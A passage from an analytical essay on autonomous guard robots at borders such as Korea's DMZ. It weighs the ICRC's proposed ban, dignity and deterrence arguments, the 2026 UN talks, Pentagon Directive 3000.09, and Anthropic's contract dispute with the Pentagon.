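The pickup truck is the hardest case for the proposal. The car in Ramadi would have reached the marines in about five seconds, too little time for an operator to approve a shot carefully. A post that could not use automatic fire against vehicles would need concrete barriers or a longer approach road, which would also protect it from mistakes.

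Israel's Sentry Tech would stay legal under the ban because a soldier fires it. The Super aEgis II probably would not in its present form. Its maker says every customer requires human confirmation, but the ban covers weapons "designed" to be triggered by the presence of people as well as those used that way. To comply, the maker might have to remove the automatic mode.

An army could not escape the ban by giving the robot a narrow description of its targets. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair of the UN expert group said on 4 September 2026 that if soldiers have picked out a particular enemy formation themselves, a weapon sent against it may fall outside the group's definition. The definition covers a weapon if soldiers give it only a category, such as armed intruders, and the weapon identifies who belongs to that category.

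The proposed ban would allow an operator to approve every alert without looking, so it needs separate rules on what human control requires. The ICRC's clause also applies only to lethal weapons, which could leave out a robot that fires rubber bullets by itself. The new text covers only the law of armed conflict, although the ICRC fears that police would acquire these weapons once armies had developed them.

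The ICRC also supports the ban because armed groups and criminals could obtain or modify such weapons. Its other reason is that it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using them against people would not create a significant risk of killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Defectors cross even Korea's DMZ, which is probably the best candidate for an exception because few civilians can get into it, and a battle there would leave wounded soldiers in front of the guns.

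### Dignity

Better software could resolve the ICRC's worry about mistakes, but not the objection that a machine should not kill even a correctly identified person. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that killing is legitimate only if a human has considered the reasons for and against it in that case. He compared this to a trial, in which the accused is entitled to have people judge him. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2013 report that a human should make the decision to take a life. He later argued that a machine reduces its target to data and leaves him nobody to ask for mercy.

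This would protect the bomber at the perimeter as well as the farmer. The bomber cannot fairly object that the guard defends itself, but on this view he can still object that nobody considered whether to kill him.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejected such arguments in a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, set out three of his replies before disputing them:

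- The objection treats the machine as though it decided to kill in the way a person does. In fact people decide, when they program it, which kinds of target it will attack.
- Soldiers have long killed people whom nobody selected individually. In "reconnaissance by fire", for example, they shoot at places where an enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there.
- A ban based on dignity would apply "even if doing so would lead to fewer civilian casualties".

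Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who fires into a hedge still understands what it is to kill someone and can take responsibility for it, while a machine can do neither and its programmers don't know whom it will meet. They also argue that critics don't have to believe humans behave well in war, because the law was written for flawed people and depends on human judgement that a machine doesn't have.

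Heller's examples show that impersonal killing is old, but not that it is acceptable. Most states have banned landmines, which are among the most impersonal weapons.

His point about casualties is harder to answer. Suppose human sentries would kill three harmless people out of every thousand who approach, and a robot would kill two. A ban would then lead to one more death per thousand. Defenders of dignity can reply that some acts, such as torture, are wrong even when they save lives. But torture harms one person for the benefit of others, while in this case the robot makes every farmer who walks past the post safer than a human sentry would. A farmer who knew only these rates would have good reason to choose to face the robot.

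He might choose differently if he thought a human would listen to him. The girl with the goats lived because the soldiers on the mountain showed more mercy than the law required. Heller's comparison should count such mercy because it saves lives.

The dignity argument also requires more than human approval of each strike. Schwarz and Renic cite a targeting system whose operators could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each, hardly enough time to consider a person's case. If dignity is the reason to ban automatic fire, it is also a reason to ban nearly automatic approvals, but the ICRC's clause on human targets would not ban them.

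### Precision and existing law

Opponents of a ban also say that it would lead to civilian deaths. Hitoshi Nasu, one of the two critics of the American manual's new presumption, and the roboticist Christopher Korpela argue this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. They expect autonomous weapons to need less explosive because they can get close to their targets, and they say the weapons could call off an attack if their sensors detected civilians.

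These benefits are mostly irrelevant at a guard post. A sentry's rifle is already precise, and the farmer dies because the guard misidentified him. Sensors that call off an attack would be valuable there, but the ban would not affect them, because an army can fit a human-operated gun with software that can only stop it from firing.

Nasu and Korpela also argue that a treaty is unnecessary because the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably or can't be directed at lawful targets, and because each state remains accountable for how its commanders and operators use autonomous weapons.

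A ban would still be useful because the existing rule depends on facts that are hard to establish. To show that a guard robot is too unreliable to be lawful, someone has to measure its errors at a real post and decide how many are too many, and the army that owns the robot controls most of the evidence. Under a ban, an inspector would need to know only whether the robot can fire at a person without a human's command. However, a ban would forbid very accurate robots as well as unreliable ones.

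It may be hard to find out whether a guard robot can fire without human approval, a question long disputed in the case of the SGR-A1. Inspectors could verify a physical break in the firing circuit more easily than a software setting, but few armies would want foreigners examining guns on their front line.

Nasu and Korpela's remaining objection is that the states investing most in these weapons would not join a ban, so it would disarm only law-abiding states. States that joined could still use guns that fire only after a person approves, so their disadvantage would depend on how much they lost by waiting for that approval.

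### What approval costs in soldiers and seconds

South Korea's shortage of conscripts is a weak reason for letting robots fire by themselves, although it is often given as a reason for using robots. In the earlier example, alarms waited about six seconds when one operator covered five guns. At that ratio, with a gun every 500 metres along the 250-kilometre border, the army would need 100 operators at a time, or about 500 people to fill the shifts. That is less than a tenth of the 6,000 guards it plans to keep.

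Manpower matters more in a large attack. Velez-Green argues that waves of attackers, or intrusions at several points at once, could overwhelm people who control many guns, and that a sniper could escape in the moment it takes to approve a shot. Seoul is only 35 miles from the border, so the defenders must hold their line until reinforcements arrive. An enemy might also cut the cables.

Automatic fire is easiest to defend during an invasion, when nearly everyone running at the fence is an enemy soldier. An army could keep the automatic mode locked and let only a senior commander unlock it once an invasion had begun. The ICRC's wording would forbid that too, since it applies "in all circumstances". One reason to be so strict is that someone has to decide whether an invasion has begun, and may have only minutes and bad reports to go on, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Another is that the guns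 would keep firing at soldiers who had thrown away their rifles, unless the software recognised that they were surrendering.

### Whether a guard robot deters war

Some campaigners fear that robots will make governments more willing to fight, since fewer of their own soldiers will die. Heyns warned that armed conflict might no longer be a last resort. Velez-Green argues that a robot on a fixed border makes war less likely, because leaders start wars when they expect to gain something, and a stronger defence makes that less likely. A robot does not get tired or frightened, and one that can fire without waiting for permission is the hardest to overrun. In this view, such robots give North Korea less reason to attack.

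One of his conditions is that the robots stay in one place and have a short range, so that they cannot take part in an invasion. Another is that states agree on the proper uses of such weapons, ways to verify them and consequences for violators. He also accepts that the argument applies only along borders where armies can keep civilians out.

Velez-Green is right that a gun bolted to a tower is a poor weapon for conquest, which answers much of the campaigners' fear in this case. His claim about deterrence has less support. A defence deters only an enemy who believes in it, and he says that South Korea could not admit to an automatic mode if it had one. North Korea may suspect that the mode exists, but a demonstration would deter it more.

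The extra deterrence is also likely to be small. North Korea already faces artillery, aircraft, minefields and an alliance with the United States, and a machine gun with a range of 800 metres adds little to them. Velez-Green thinks even a robot that waits for approval to fire would drastically improve South Korea's monitoring and reactions, so much of the benefit does not depend on automatic fire. The two Koreas had avoided a full-scale war for more than half a century before the robot was first tested, so it is hard to credit the robot with the peace since then.

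South Korea has to weigh any gain against the risk of an incident. If a gun automatically shot a lost North Korean patrol, the North would see South Korean fire across the line, and Seoul might need hours to find out what had happened. That risk exists every night, even in ordinary times, while automatic fire helps only if the North is seriously considering an attack.

### The expert group's report

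Governments have disagreed over these arguments in Geneva since 2014. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations at the review conference of December 2021. Forty states wanted new law at the time.

The expert group later spent 30 days over three years drafting elements of a possible instrument, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later. According to his summary, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, describes how people exercise them, and includes measures on accountability. Users must also be able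 to understand a weapon's likely effects.

The draft from earlier in the year had included the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Delegates described the requirement in ways that would allow a guard robot considerable autonomy. Italy said that people can exercise control directly or indirectly. Türkiye declared before the adoption that the wording created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. On that reading, a commander who set a robot's limits in the afternoon could claim to control what it did at midnight.

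The ICRC complained in August that the draft did not ban targeting people and no longer limited targets to those that are military by nature. Nothing in the chair's summary suggests that the group later included either. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text further. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability or reliability. For guard robots, the removal of reliability from the text may matter most, because a requirement to measure it could have forced armies to find out how often their robots mistake farmers for attackers.

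### The review conference of November 2026

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a non-binding resolution calling for negotiations. Anews reports that, according to the ICRC, 163 states supported it. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots then asked the review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

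The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing without human control, but the proposal failed. States instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the instrument, Anews reports.

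The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles, chiefly because they did not want a binding instrument. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, says Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

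| State | What it wanted in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new bans or restrictions; each state to choose its own form of human control; more discussion in the expert group |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Israel | No binding instrument, according to ABC Color |
| South Korea | Further talks under the same convention, with all the major states taking part |
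| India | More deliberation, and no stigma attached to the technology |
| China | A mandate that everyone could accept |
| Austria, Brazil and their five partners | Negotiations on rules against killing without human control |

Most of these positions come from the September transcript, so some may have changed by November. Israel's position comes from a single news report that gives no details of the country's reasoning.

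South Korea, the country with the most direct interest in guard robots, was cautious. On 3 September its delegate was ready to accept the chair's draft as it stood, saying "we are actually there", while Russia and the United States wanted further changes (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). A week later South Korea warned against moving the issue to another forum, but neither asked for a binding treaty nor rejected one. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, so it would have restricted South Korea little at the border.

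Support for a treaty has grown. Campaigners counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and more than 95 expressed support for a treaty during the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. Those states could negotiate in the General Assembly or on their own, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Israel and the two Koreas probably would not join one that the major powers had rejected. Any effect on guard robots would then have to be indirect, for instance through parts makers in countries that had signed, or through buyers who did not want a weapon that most of the world had banned.

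### The Pentagon's own rule

The United States opposes a treaty but has a policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

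One exemption from the review covers operator-supervised systems that defend a staffed installation against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It applies only to "materiel" targets, such as incoming missiles. The 2012 version more explicitly ruled out selecting humans as targets. A gun that shot down rockets over a barracks would be exempt, but a robot at the gate that fired at people by itself would need the full review. A robot at an unstaffed post, like those South Korea is planning, would also need it if an American commander wanted it to fire automatically.

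The directive and the ICRC both treat human targets differently from equipment. The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, while the Pentagon has senior officials review them first. The directive is only an internal order, so the Department can change it without the consent of Congress or other countries.

### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It had supplied its language model, Claude, to the American military on the condition that the model not be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two conditions. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was much narrower than Asaro's or Heyns's. He thought such weapons might one day be vital to national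 defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

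The argument was mainly about whether a supplier may limit what an army does with its product. Pentagon officials said this was for the law and the government to decide. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for a ban because the army can buy from someone else. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A guard robot may not even need a language model, since Samsung had built the SGR-A1 years before Anthropic existed.
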